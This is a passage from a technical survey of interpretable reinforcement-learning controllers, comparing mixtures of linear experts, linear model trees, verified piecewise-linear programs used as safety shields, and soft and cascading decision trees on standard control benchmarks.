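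Without a further measure, the router might settle early on a few favourites, because an expert that never acts has little chance to improve. *SMoSE* therefore adds two load-balancing penalties to the training objective. The first adds up each expert's weight over a batch of states and computes

½ · (standard deviation of the eight totals / their mean)².

This is 0 if the experts share the batch equally and 3.5 if one expert receives all of it. The second penalty has the same form but uses the probability that each expert would be selected if random noise disturbed the router's scores.

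The table compares the mixture with two networks that *SMoSE* trained by the same algorithm, one large and one with about as many parameters as the mixture. The scores for all three are averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. The last column gives the best score among the other readable controllers.

| Task | SMoSE | Large network | Network of equal size | Best readable rival |
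|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,358 | 4,021 | 1,090 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,636 | 3,224 | 2,005 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 5,255 | 4,894 | 2,211 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 11,810 | 8,992 | 6,389 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −3.8 | −4.0 | −58.5 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 69 | 72 | 280 |

On Walker2d, SMoSE's eight linear rules come within about 3% of the large network's return. By comparison, Ringer and Tokic's plain trees kept only 46% of their teacher's return on a task of the same name. On HalfCheetah and Ant, SMoSE earns about 62% of the large network's return. The network with the same number of parameters as SMoSE beats it on every task except Walker2d, so the readable form usually reduces return even at equal size.

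The comparison with interpretable rivals is much weaker. *SMoSE* took their scores from plots in other papers. The best rival on Hopper and Ant, from *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020), was tested in a different simulator. Its scores for Ant and HalfCheetah are also identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

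On HalfCheetah, adding experts helps only up to a point. The return rises from 6,350 with three experts to 7,925 with 16, but only to 7,970 with 32, so having too few regions can't explain the whole gap to 11,810. On Swimmer, the return stays between 44 and 47 regardless of the number of experts. Simple controllers can evidently do well on this task, since the competing genetic programs (small formulas that an algorithm improves by mutation and selection) reached about 280 and Ringer and Tokic's plain tree reached 355. Both of the networks in the table also did badly, so the training algorithm or its settings probably explain much of the poor result.

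SMoSE was trained without a neural teacher, so the percentages above compare two separately trained controllers and are not evidence about distillation. *SMoSE* also does not verify any properties of its controllers.

### Reading the rules and the router

*SMoSE* describes every expert in words. The Reacher policy is the easiest to follow because it uses only four quantities: the target's two coordinates and the fingertip's offset from the target along each axis. Expert 8, for example, acts when the fingertip is well above the target on the y-axis. It turns the first joint towards the target and the second away from it.

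Several experts push the arm away from the target. For one of them, *SMoSE* suggests that the movement builds momentum for a later expert to use. That may be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the expert's formula alone, because it depends on which experts act next and how the arm moves. The reader also has to compare the expert's score with seven others to work out when it acts.

*SMoSE* distils the trained router into decision trees to make its choices easier to understand. It labels the states stored during training with the router's choices and fits eight trees of depth 3, each of which predicts whether the router would choose a particular expert. Because the trees make separate predictions, two may select their experts for the same state, or none may. The controller still uses the linear router to choose experts.

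### Other kinds of gate

Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator also applies one linear rule at a time, but a neural network chooses the rule. They trained versions with 8 and 64 rules using soft actor-critic on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The normalised scores were 0.81 with 8 rules, 0.85 with 64, and 0.87 for an ordinary neural policy. The 8-rule version was at most 3% worse than the neural policy on 57% of the tasks.

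The small HyperCombinator and SMoSE both have eight linear rules, but HyperCombinator came closer to matching its neural counterpart, possibly because of the shape of the regions. A linear router gives each rule a single convex region, while a neural gate can give it a complicated region made of many separate pieces. This would also explain why adding experts improved SMoSE so little on HalfCheetah. The tasks and scoring differ, however, so the comparison is only suggestive. Longer training also widened the gap between HyperCombinator and the neural policy, which overtook both HyperCombinator versions on Cheetah run after about a million steps.

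The neural gate that provides this flexibility is a serious drawback. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, while the neural policy it replaces has only two layers. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that a person can read the rule in use but not the reason for choosing it. An input with zero weight in the current rule can still have determined which rule applies. A verifier would also have to analyse the gate, although the surrogate was meant to remove the need for a neural network.

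Akrour and colleagues avoid the jumps by blending. Each of their experts consists of a prototype state and one constant action. In state s, expert i has the weight w_i = c_i·exp(−τ·‖s − s_i‖²), which shrinks with the distance between s and the prototype s_i, where c_i is learned and τ is fixed. The average command is

(w₁a₁ + … + w_K·a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1).

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero. With two experts whose weights are 3 and 1, the command is (3a₁ + a₂)/5. Far from all the prototypes, the weights and the command approach zero, which also lets an operator see that the state is unfamiliar. Prototypes must be states that the system has visited, so that a person can recognise them. Ten prototypes were enough for a walking gait on a four-legged robot with 28 inputs. But the controller isn't piecewise linear, and its exponentials would be difficult for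 an SMT solver to handle, just as those of a soft MoËT are.

### Whether to copy a network at all

All three of these models learned directly by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating a network. Akrour and colleagues give two reasons for this choice, and *SMoSE* repeats them. The first is that small differences between a network and its copy accumulate over an episode, as Ross and colleagues showed for behaviour cloning. The second is that a simple controller may need a different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling where the network runs, and it would never learn that strategy by imitation.

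An experiment by Wabartha and Pineau seems to support them. They trained a large network on Cheetah run, used it to label a million stored states, and fitted students with one hidden layer of 32 units to those labels. The students reduced their error but earned returns of only about 120 or less, while the HyperCombinator with eight rules reached around 800. Adding states that the students themselves had visited did not help.

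Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the students may have been too small. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because networks with only four hidden units, which they trained directly and apparently on the same task, earned around 400. Since this form can earn 400, much of the shortfall in students that earned around 100 must come from the imitation. It's not clear how far this carries over to piecewise-linear surrogates, because the students were small networks and the fitting was simple. But it does show that distillation may miss a good controller of a given form even when one exists.

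### Regions drawn by a tree

A linear model tree is an axis-aligned tree with a linear rule at each leaf, so its regions are boxes. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) distilled a neural controller into such a tree. The teacher steers a simulated ship to its berth from up to 400 metres away. It receives nine inputs, including the ship's position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and sets the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them.

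The tree grows as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression for each output to all the data.
2. For each leaf, try a grid of thresholds on each input. Fit new regressions on both sides of each threshold, and note which split reduces the error most.
3. Carry out the split that gives the largest improvement anywhere in the tree.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum number of leaves.

The limit applies to the number of leaves, not to depth, so the tree can grow deep where the teacher's behaviour is far from linear and stay shallow elsewhere. Small random changes to the thresholds and the order of splits produce a different tree on each run, so the search can escape some bad early choices.

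Gjærum and colleagues found it harder to get the training data right than to get the tree right. They began with random states, then let the tree steer the ship and collected more samples from the episodes in which it failed. As in DAgger, the teacher supplied further labels where the student had made mistakes.

The final tree had 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15. Over 1,000 episodes, its average error on each output was between 7.6% and 9.3% of that output's range. When the tree controlled the ship, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did. Gjærum and colleagues don't report returns, so it is unknown how much of the network's return the tree recovered. The errors were largest far from the harbour, where the tree followed the network's commands noisily. The tree and the network differed most in episodes where the network failed, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest that such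 a disagreement could trigger an alarm.

Each leaf has five rules with ten weights each, so the tree has about 34,000 weights, around a fifth as many as the network. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) acknowledges that a person cannot follow the tree as a whole, though parts of it remain readable. The paper uses one tree for all five outputs because a single tree is simpler and five separate trees would take much longer to build.

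Gjærum and colleagues therefore use the tree to explain single decisions while the network steers the ship. Within a leaf, the importance of an input is its weight times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products. If a leaf computes 2x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the products are 6 and −2 and the importances are 0.75 and −0.25. This measure ignores the tests that led to the leaf, even though they also depend on the inputs. The explanation can also change abruptly when the ship's state moves into another leaf. It treats the force and angle of one thruster separately, although they only make sense together.

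Linear model U-trees instead copy the teacher's Q-values. Each leaf predicts the value of every action with a linear function, and the controller takes the action with the highest value, so the leaf's box splits further into polyhedra, one for each action. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, point out that these trees performed significantly worse than their teachers. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found that pruning a finished tree brought its Q-values closer to the teacher's, while limiting its growth in advance made little difference. Others train trees with linear leaves directly, by gradient descent. Hellouin de Menibus (2025), in a bachelor's thesis, argues that the fixed structure of such trees makes them needlessly complex, and proposes sparse piecewise-linear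 trees instead.

### Regions drawn by a proof

Routers and trees divide the states into regions to fit the data or to earn return, and a verifier then has to work with those regions. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) instead first prove a linear rule safe on some set of states and then make that set the rule's region. Their method needs equations for how the system moves, a set of start states and a set of unsafe states.

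The first step fits one linear rule to the network. A random search changes the rule's weights slightly in opposite directions, runs both versions in the simulator, and moves the weights towards the version that stays closer to the network's actions. It also penalizes unsafe states heavily. The rule therefore learns from the states it reaches itself, as in DAgger, and learns to avoid unsafe states that the network might enter.

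The second step looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that the controlled system, once inside, provably never leaves. The method describes this set by a polynomial E, usually of degree 4, and asks a solver for coefficients that satisfy three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the rule takes the system from s to s′ in one step

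E is positive in every unsafe state. The system starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof covers unlimited time, whereas Vasić and colleagues' proofs for CartPole covered ten steps. The conditions don't involve the network.

If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method halves the range of start states around a chosen point, fits a new rule to the smaller range and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, the method stores the rule with its invariant. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the stored invariants cover all the original start states. If they don't, Z3 supplies a start state that they miss, and the process begins again from there. The resulting program applies the rule paired with the first stored invariant that contains the current state.

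Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on an oscillator with position x and velocity y. The start states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and the system is unsafe if either value leaves the range from −5 to 5. The first attempt produced the rule 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant that left out the start state (2.249, 2). The first invariant's polynomial is about +1,130 there, so the first proof doesn't apply. The second attempt started from that state and produced the rule 0.88x − 2.34y. Its polynomial is about −164 there, so the program applies the second rule and commands about −2.7. The two invariants cover every start state only when combined.

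The combined program is safe because each rule keeps the system inside that rule's invariant. The first rule acts everywhere in the first invariant, and the second acts in the part of the second invariant outside the first. If the second rule moves the system into the first invariant, the first rule takes over permanently. The system can only move up the list, so a program with k rules switches at most k − 1 times.

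These regions are hard for a person to read. The program for a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright has three rules. The first is −17.28η − 10.09ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity, and the second is nearly the same. It is easy to see that both push against the lean, but the condition for each rule is a polynomial with 15 coefficients, some in the tens of thousands.

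### The program as a shield

Because a proof about the program does not cover the network it imitates, Zhu and colleagues keep the network as the controller and use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that would follow from the network's action. If that state lies inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the system inside the invariant.

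They tested the shield on 15 control problems with 2 to 18 variables, running each for 1,000 episodes of 5,000 steps. Seven of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | Variables | Linear rules | Synthesis time | Failures without shield | Overrides with shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 1 | 160 s | 0 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
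| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield prevented every failure. Across all 15 problems, synthesis took 41 to 1,217 seconds, and the shield increased running time by 2.0% to 21.3%. Even the 93,703 overrides on the oscillator were less than 2% of its five million decisions.

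Only four of the 15 problems needed more than one linear rule, so most of the study tests single linear controllers. One of the four is CartPole, although a mixture by Vasić and colleagues balanced a pole with a single linear rule. Zhu and colleagues also required the cart to stay within 0.3 metres of the centre and needed a proof for every start state. The number of regions in such a program depends on what the solver can prove, and a rule might work well over a much larger area than its invariant covers.

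The program is a poorer controller than the network. Zhu and colleagues don't report return, but they measured how many steps each took to bring the system to a steady state. The program alone was slower than the shielded network on all 15 problems. The difference was small for a DC motor (12.2 steps against 11.9) and large for CartPole (1,913 against 681) and a self-driving car (514 against 146). Replacing the network with the program would keep the safety proof but make performance considerably worse.

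The degree of the polynomial limits how far the method scales. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has as many coefficients as there are ways to choose d items from n + d. The eight-car platoon has 16 variables, which gives 153 coefficients at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and about 735,000 at degree 8. The solver took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, and found nothing within two hours at degree 8. But a low degree can be too rigid. For the pendulum, the solver failed at degree 2 within the same two-hour limit but succeeded at degree 4 in 23 seconds.

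The guarantee also depends on how well the equations describe the real system. The proof treats time as steps of 0.01 seconds and approximates terms that aren't polynomials. It can allow for bounded disturbances, but a real system that departs further from its model could leave the invariant. The search for rules may also never finish. If the range of start states keeps shrinking without a proof, the start state may be unsafe for any controller, or a linear rule may be too simple.

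When the system changes, building a new shield can be faster than training a new network. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the CartPole pole by 0.15 metres and built a new shield in 239 seconds. The large networks they used in that test had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train.

One of their experiments supports copying a network instead of training the simple controller directly. They wanted a linear rule that keeps a pendulum upright with commands between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search on the reward found one, despite many attempts at tuning. Their method, guided by a trained network, found one quickly. Taken with the failed students on Cheetah run, this suggests that neither copying nor direct training is better in general. A teacher can help when the simple controller can follow its strategy, and the pendulum is a much easier case than a running robot.

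### Surrogates that hold only locally

Some surrogates cover only part of the state space. LIME, a widely used explanation method, samples inputs near one state and fits a sparse linear model to the network's outputs there. Mern and colleagues warn that a small change in the samples can produce a very different linear model.

Their own surrogate is a tree that describes what the network will do from one start state. Each node is an action, and each path from the root is a possible sequence of future actions. To build the tree, they simulate many copies of the system from the same state and group the copies at each step by the action the network would choose. If there are too many different actions, copies with rare actions join the group whose action is nearly as good for them. Each node also shows the probability of reaching it and the expected return.

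The tree can restrict the network while it runs, so that at each step the network chooses only among the actions the tree lists next. At the end of a branch, the method builds a new tree. An operator who approves a tree therefore knows that the actions will follow one of its branches. On a simulated task of deciding which cities should receive vaccines first, the network scored −149.8 on its own and −152.2 when restricted by the trees, while a LIME surrogate scored −184.2. The small loss doesn't show that a readable model could replace the network, because the network still made the choices.

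The guarantee about branches does not cover safety, because the simulations sample only some of the possible futures. Combining many local surrogates, one for each of many states, would not guarantee a safe controller either. A linear model that fits the network well at the sampled points may be far off between them. Even if the fit were perfect, rules that are each safe in their own region can fail when the system moves from one region to another.

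Checking each rule separately can miss instability caused by switching between them. Suppose one rule moves the system from (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another moves it from (x, y) to (0, 2x). Either rule alone brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. Now apply the first rule where |y| is greater than |x| and the second everywhere else. Starting from (1, 0), the second and first rules alternate, moving the state to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and it keeps growing without bound.

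The invariants of Zhu and colleagues exclude this case. The region where |x| is at least |y| cannot be the second rule's invariant, because that rule sends (1, 0) straight out of it.

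## Soft decision trees

A piecewise-linear controller's output can jump when the state crosses a border, because one rule completely replaces another. A soft decision tree avoids these jumps by sending each state down both branches of every test, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the state, and blending the outputs of all the leaves. The probabilities also vary smoothly with the weights in the tests, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, as it does a neural network.

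### Probabilities in place of thresholds

A node of an oblique tree sends state x to the right if w·x > b. Node i of a soft tree sends it right with probability

p_i(x) = σ(α(w_i·x − b_i)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and left with probability 1 − p_i(x). The sigmoid function σ also gives the first expert's weight in a mixture with two experts. Here it equals 0.5 where w_i·x = b_i, and the constant α sets the sharpness of the test. If w_i·x exceeds b_i by 0.2, the probability of going right is 0.55 with α = 1, 0.88 with α = 10 and almost exactly 1 with α = 100. As α grows, the soft tree approaches the oblique tree with the same weights and thresholds.

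The weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If the root sends a state right with probability 0.4 and the next node sends it left with probability 0.9, the leaf at the end of that path has weight 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each node only divides what reaches it, so the weights of all the leaves add up to one. The output is the weighted sum

output(x) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x)·Q_ℓ,

where P_ℓ(x) is the weight of leaf ℓ and Q_ℓ is the fixed content of that leaf. For continuous actions, Q_ℓ is a command. For discrete actions, it is a list of probabilities, one for each action. In a hard tree, one leaf has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.

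This is the formula for a mixture of experts in which every expert is a constant and the gate is arranged as a tree. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, call the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because each leaf's answer does not depend on the input. With two leaves, the tree is equivalent to an ordinary softmax gate, so the best CartPole mixture of Vasić and colleagues, which has two experts of depth 0, is also a soft tree with one node. With eight leaves the two gates differ, because a softmax gate computes eight scores that each affect every expert's weight, while a tree has seven nodes, only three of which affect any one leaf's weight.

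### A smooth controller from two leaves

Suppose a soft tree has one node and two leaves, with the command +1 on the right and −1 on the left. With z = α(w·x − b), the output is

σ(z)·(+1) + (1 − σ(z))·(−1) = 2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2).

The command is 0 at z = 0, 0.46 at z = 1, 0.76 at z = 2 and 0.96 at z = 4. Near z = 0 it is close to z/2, so the tree behaves like a linear controller. Further out it levels off and stays between −1 and +1, so a motor with those limits needs no separate clipping rule.

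A hard tree with constant leaves can only approximate this curve in steps. The commands span a range of 2, so with n leaves the largest error is at least 1/n. Keeping the error below 0.05 takes more than 20 leaves if the tree can test w·x directly, and even more if its splits are axis-aligned. On the pole-balancing task where Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree chattered, a soft tree with one decision node and leaves of +3 and −3 would vary the force smoothly over the whole range, but they did not try one.

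Discrete actions remove most of this advantage. If the two leaves stand for "push right" and "push left" and the controller takes the more probable action, the command flips at z = 0, as in an oblique tree with one test. The remaining advantages are the slanted boundaries and the option of training by gradient descent. The studies of distilled controllers below all use discrete actions, so they do not test the smoothness illustrated by the two-leaf example.

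### Fitting a soft tree to a network

Frosst and Hinton developed their method for classification, and later work on controllers adopted it. They choose the depth, which fixes the number of nodes and leaves, and then train all the parameters together, whereas CART adds one split at a time without changing earlier ones.

For a training input x, let T_k be the probability that the teacher gives to class or action k, and Q_k^ℓ the probability stored in leaf ℓ. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over the leaves according to their weights:

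L(x) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x)·(−Σ_k T_k·log Q_k^ℓ).

(The formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative sum, which is undefined, but the text around it describes this loss.)

Suppose the teacher gives two actions the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. One leaf stores 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.36, and the other stores 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 1.12. If the leaf weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.59. Gradient descent can lower it by moving the stored probabilities towards the teacher's, or by changing the node so that the first leaf gets more weight for this state. With leaf weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.51.

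Because this loss scores each leaf separately, it is lowest when the best leaf has all the weight. That suits a tree that uses the output of one leaf, but not a smooth controller. With leaves of +1 and −1 again and a teacher command of 0.5, the squared errors of the two leaves are 0.25 and 2.25, so the loss is lowest when the +1 leaf has weight 1 and the command is 1. A loss on the blended output instead reaches zero when the +1 leaf has weight 0.75. A soft tree for continuous commands therefore needs a loss on the blended output.

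Training can also stall. A node that sends nearly everything to one side has a nearly flat sigmoid, so gradient descent hardly changes it. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 0.5. Frosst and Hinton therefore add a penalty that keeps both branches in use. For each node they compute r, the average probability of going right, in which each input counts in proportion to its chance of reaching the node. The node's penalty is

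−λ·2^(−d)·(0.5·log r + 0.5·log(1 − r)),

where λ sets the overall strength and d is the node's depth. Leaving out the first two factors, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 when 99% of the inputs go one way. It weakens with depth because a node near the bottom may have good reason to split its few inputs unevenly. Such a node also sees little data in each batch, so Frosst and Hinton average r over a longer run of batches there.

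The assumption behind the penalty may suit control less well than classification. Perhaps one state in a thousand calls for emergency braking, and a node near the root that separates those states from the rest would incur a large penalty. Sampling them more often, as VIPER does, would reduce the penalty.

A trained soft decision tree can output either the weighted average of all its leaves or only the leaf with the largest weight. Frosst and Hinton found the average marginally more accurate but chose the single leaf because the tests along one path are enough to explain its output. In a tree of depth 8, that is 8 tests instead of 255.

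Following the more probable branch at each node does not always lead to the most probable leaf. Suppose the root sends a state left with probability 0.6, and the left node splits it 0.55 to 0.45, giving leaf weights of 0.33 and 0.27. The right node splits the remaining 0.4 in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, giving leaf weights of 0.36 and 0.04. The most probable leaf is then on the right, even though the left branch is more probable at the root. Such cases are rare when the tests are sharp.

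Frosst and Hinton tested whether a soft tree is more accurate when it learns from a teacher network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, while the teacher reached 99.21%. Training the tree on a combination of the labels and the teacher's probabilities raised its accuracy to 96.76%, which closes about half the gap. On a dataset of letters described by simple numerical features, the teacher reached 95.9%, and distillation raised the tree's accuracy only from 78.0% to 81.0%.

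A teacher's action probabilities contain more information than its chosen action. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues point out in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) that when a trained policy gives two actions nearly equal probabilities, it has no clear preference between them. In their example, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid to the top right corner, and in most cells moving up and moving right are equally good. A student trained only on the chosen action in each cell has to reproduce an arbitrary pattern, while a leaf fitted to the probabilities can store a probability of one half for each action.

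### Soft and hard copies of the same network

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted soft trees and ordinary axis-aligned trees to the same neural teachers. The best soft tree did not achieve a higher return than the best ordinary tree on any of the three tasks. They tested depths from 2 to 9 on the first two tasks. They used plain behaviour cloning and fitted the trees to the teachers' chosen actions rather than their probabilities, so the soft trees lacked the richer targets that had helped in Frosst and Hinton's experiments.

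On CartPole, the teacher network had 38,531 parameters and balanced the pole for all 200 steps in each of 100 test episodes. The training data came from 750 episodes and contained equal numbers of both actions. Hard trees matched the teacher at every depth except 3. Soft trees matched it at depths 2 to 5 and at depth 7, but not at 6, 8 or 9. The smallest hard tree that averaged 200 steps had three tests, which Dahlin and colleagues count as 6 parameters, while the smallest soft tree that did so had 52 parameters. Three thresholds approximate a slanted boundary badly, but were evidently enough to keep the pole up for 200 steps.

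In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, losing a point per step for up to 200 steps. The teacher averaged −154, much worse than the −105 of Vasić and colleagues' teacher. Hard trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the −154 average. Among the soft trees, only the one of depth 5 came close, with a confidence interval that overlapped the teacher's. Deeper soft trees copied the teacher less accurately, which Dahlin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

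The depth-5 soft tree has only 31 tests and 190 parameters. It is unclear whether it is smaller than the hard trees it is compared with, because the paper lists 330 parameters for the hard tree of depth 7, but its own rule of two parameters per test gives a tree of that depth at most 254.

The soft trees failed outright on CarRacing, where the controller has to drive a lap using a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. Hard trees of depth 16 or more matched the network on each of three tracks, and a single hard tree of depth 20 matched it on all three. The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference. Each node of a soft tree has a weight for each of the 9,216 pixels, so even a tree of depth 4 would have about 138,000 weights in its tests, fitted to only roughly 2,300 to 4,100 frames. A hard tree tests only one pixel at each node. The hard trees' success may not carry over to driving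 in general, though, because the car starts each episode from the same point on a track that the tree was trained on.

### Trees with shared or uneven structure

Each new level doubles the size of a fixed-depth soft tree, even if some branches do not need the extra tests. Two later designs are meant to use parameters more efficiently.

*CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) introduces the cascading decision tree, which consists of two soft trees in sequence. Each leaf of the first tree computes a few new features as weighted sums of the inputs. The second tree chooses the action by testing those features instead of the original inputs. All the leaves of the first tree share the second tree, so logic that an ordinary tree would repeat on several branches appears only once.

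The idea came from a hand-written controller for LunarLander. It calculates how far to tilt and how hard to hover, using different formulas in different situations, and then uses those two numbers to pick an engine.

With 8 inputs, 4 actions and 2 features, a cascading tree of depth 3+2 has 216 parameters, while a soft tree of the same total depth has 407. Ding and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of the hand-written controller and fitted students of several sizes, with five training runs each:

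| Student on LunarLander | Depth | Parameters | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 4 | 199 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Soft tree | 5 | 407 | 87.6% | 191 |
| Soft tree | 7 | 1,655 | 88.9% | 194 |
| Cascading tree | 2+2 | 116 | 88.2% | 107 |
| Cascading tree | 3+2 | 216 | 90.4% | 200 |
| Cascading tree | 3+3 | 244 | 90.4% | 173 |

The best cascading tree did about as well as the best soft tree while using roughly an eighth as many parameters. The small difference in their returns means little, since the spread around every average was more than 120 points. From depth 4 to depth 5, the soft tree's return more than tripled while its fidelity rose by only about two percentage points, so the few extra states it got right must have mattered a great deal.

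The teacher is a hand-written controller rather than a neural network, so the table is limited evidence about distilling neural networks. This choice of teacher also favours the cascading tree, because the controller has the structure that the tree's design imitates. Ding and colleagues don't report the controller's own return, so how much of that return the trees recover is unknown, and they didn't fit an ordinary hard tree for comparison. They repeated the imitation test on CartPole, where every soft and cascading tree scored the maximum of 500.

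In a separate experiment, they trained both kinds of tree by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The cascading trees again did better than soft trees of similar size, though they did not always learn as fast as a network with at least six times as many parameters.

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, let some branches grow deeper than others. Their teacher is a network that sets a simulated heat pump to one of five power levels, given the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. The reward penalises discomfort and electricity cost. The tree grows in four steps:

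1. Train a single soft node, with its two leaves, on all the data.
2. Divide the data between the two leaves.
3. Find the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the teacher's, and replace it with a new node trained only on the data that reaches it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree has the permitted number of nodes.

Like CART, this approach fixes one split at a time. Van Puyvelde and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable, because in ordinary soft-tree training a small change near the root can alter which states every lower node receives.

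The study trained trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes on two months of data and tested them on 14 further days. Given enough nodes, the uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. The rewards appear only in a plot, so the exact gain is unknown. The study also doesn't show whether softness helps the finished controller. It includes no tree from CART or VIPER for comparison, and it uses softness only to fit the tree. After training, its method converts each node into a hard test of the single input with the largest weight.

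### What a reader loses

In the earliest of these studies, which aimed mainly at explanation, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a neural policy for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft trees. *Weekly Readings #14* (2020), a researcher's published notes on the paper, reports that the trees performed significantly worse than the network and improved only slightly with depth. Without a hard tree for comparison, we can't tell whether softness caused the shortfall.

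The input was a 10-by-10 grid around Mario. Each cell held a number for the kind of object in it, such as 0 for empty and 11 for ground. Each node has one weight per cell, and Coppens and colleagues display these 100 weights as a heat map over the grid, where bright cells show where the node's test is sensitive. According to the notes, the interpretations are only partly convincing, and the number codes are a problem because they put unrelated objects in an artificial order. In a weighted sum, an object with code 5 must count five elevenths as much as ground in the same cell, whatever the object is. A hard tree can at least isolate one code with two thresholds.

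A heat map also leaves out part of the rule. Coppens and colleagues (2021) explain that the soft tree's filters show which features matter, while their if-then rules, extracted from a Mario policy, specify the values those features must take. Many different scenes can produce the same weighted sum, so a person who knows that a node is sensitive to the cell ahead still doesn't know what that cell must contain.

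Some nodes remain readable when a tree has few inputs. Dahlin and colleagues show a CartPole tree of depth 3 whose first test depends mostly on the pole's angle. Seven of its eight leaves clearly favour one action, and the eighth gives the two actions nearly equal probability. In Frosst and Hinton's tree for the board game Connect Four, the first test makes a sensible distinction between games played along the edges and games played in the centre.

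But the amount to read grows quickly. A path in Ding and colleagues' depth-5 LunarLander tree has 5 tests of 9 numbers each, or 45 numbers, while a path in a plain tree of that depth has 5 thresholds. If the controller averages the leaves, every leaf contributes to every action, so a full explanation includes all 31 tests, or 279 numbers, plus the contents of 32 leaves. Using a single leaf shortens the explanation but gives up the smooth output. Also replacing each soft test with a hard threshold on one input can lose most of the return, and keeping the sigmoids makes the formula difficult for an SMT solver.

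Ding and colleagues also found that soft trees fitted to the same data can have quite different tests. They matched each test in one tree with the most similar test in another and averaged the differences between the weights. On CartPole, two soft trees from separate runs differed by 0.21 on this measure, while a fitted tree and a random one differed by 0.90. On LunarLander, two fitted trees differed by 0.50. The LunarLander teacher was a hand-written controller that they had converted into a tree, so they could also compare the fitted trees with the true rule. The fitted trees differed from it by 0.84, only slightly less than they differed from random trees (0.92).

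They conclude that trees fitted by imitation are not suitable for interpreting the original agent. The measure compares weights, not behaviour, and different sets of tests can produce much the same actions, so the result isn't evidence against using such a tree as the controller. But it means that someone who studied one of these LunarLander trees test by test would learn little about how the original agent makes its decisions.

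## Turning soft trees into hard ones, and training hard trees directly

A soft tree that averages its leaves is difficult to read and verify, so some researchers train one by gradient descent and then convert it into an ordinary axis-aligned tree. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual procedure, which later work calls crispification. This conversion often destroys the soft tree's return. Newer methods avoid it by training a hard tree from the start, using reinforcement learning without a teacher.

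### Crispification

The procedure changes a trained soft tree in three ways:

1. At each node, keep only the largest weight and drop the others. Dividing the threshold by that weight leaves a comparison of one input with a number.
2. Replace the sigmoid with a step, so that each state goes down one branch only.
3. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

("Largest" means largest in absolute value, and a negative weight reverses the comparison.)

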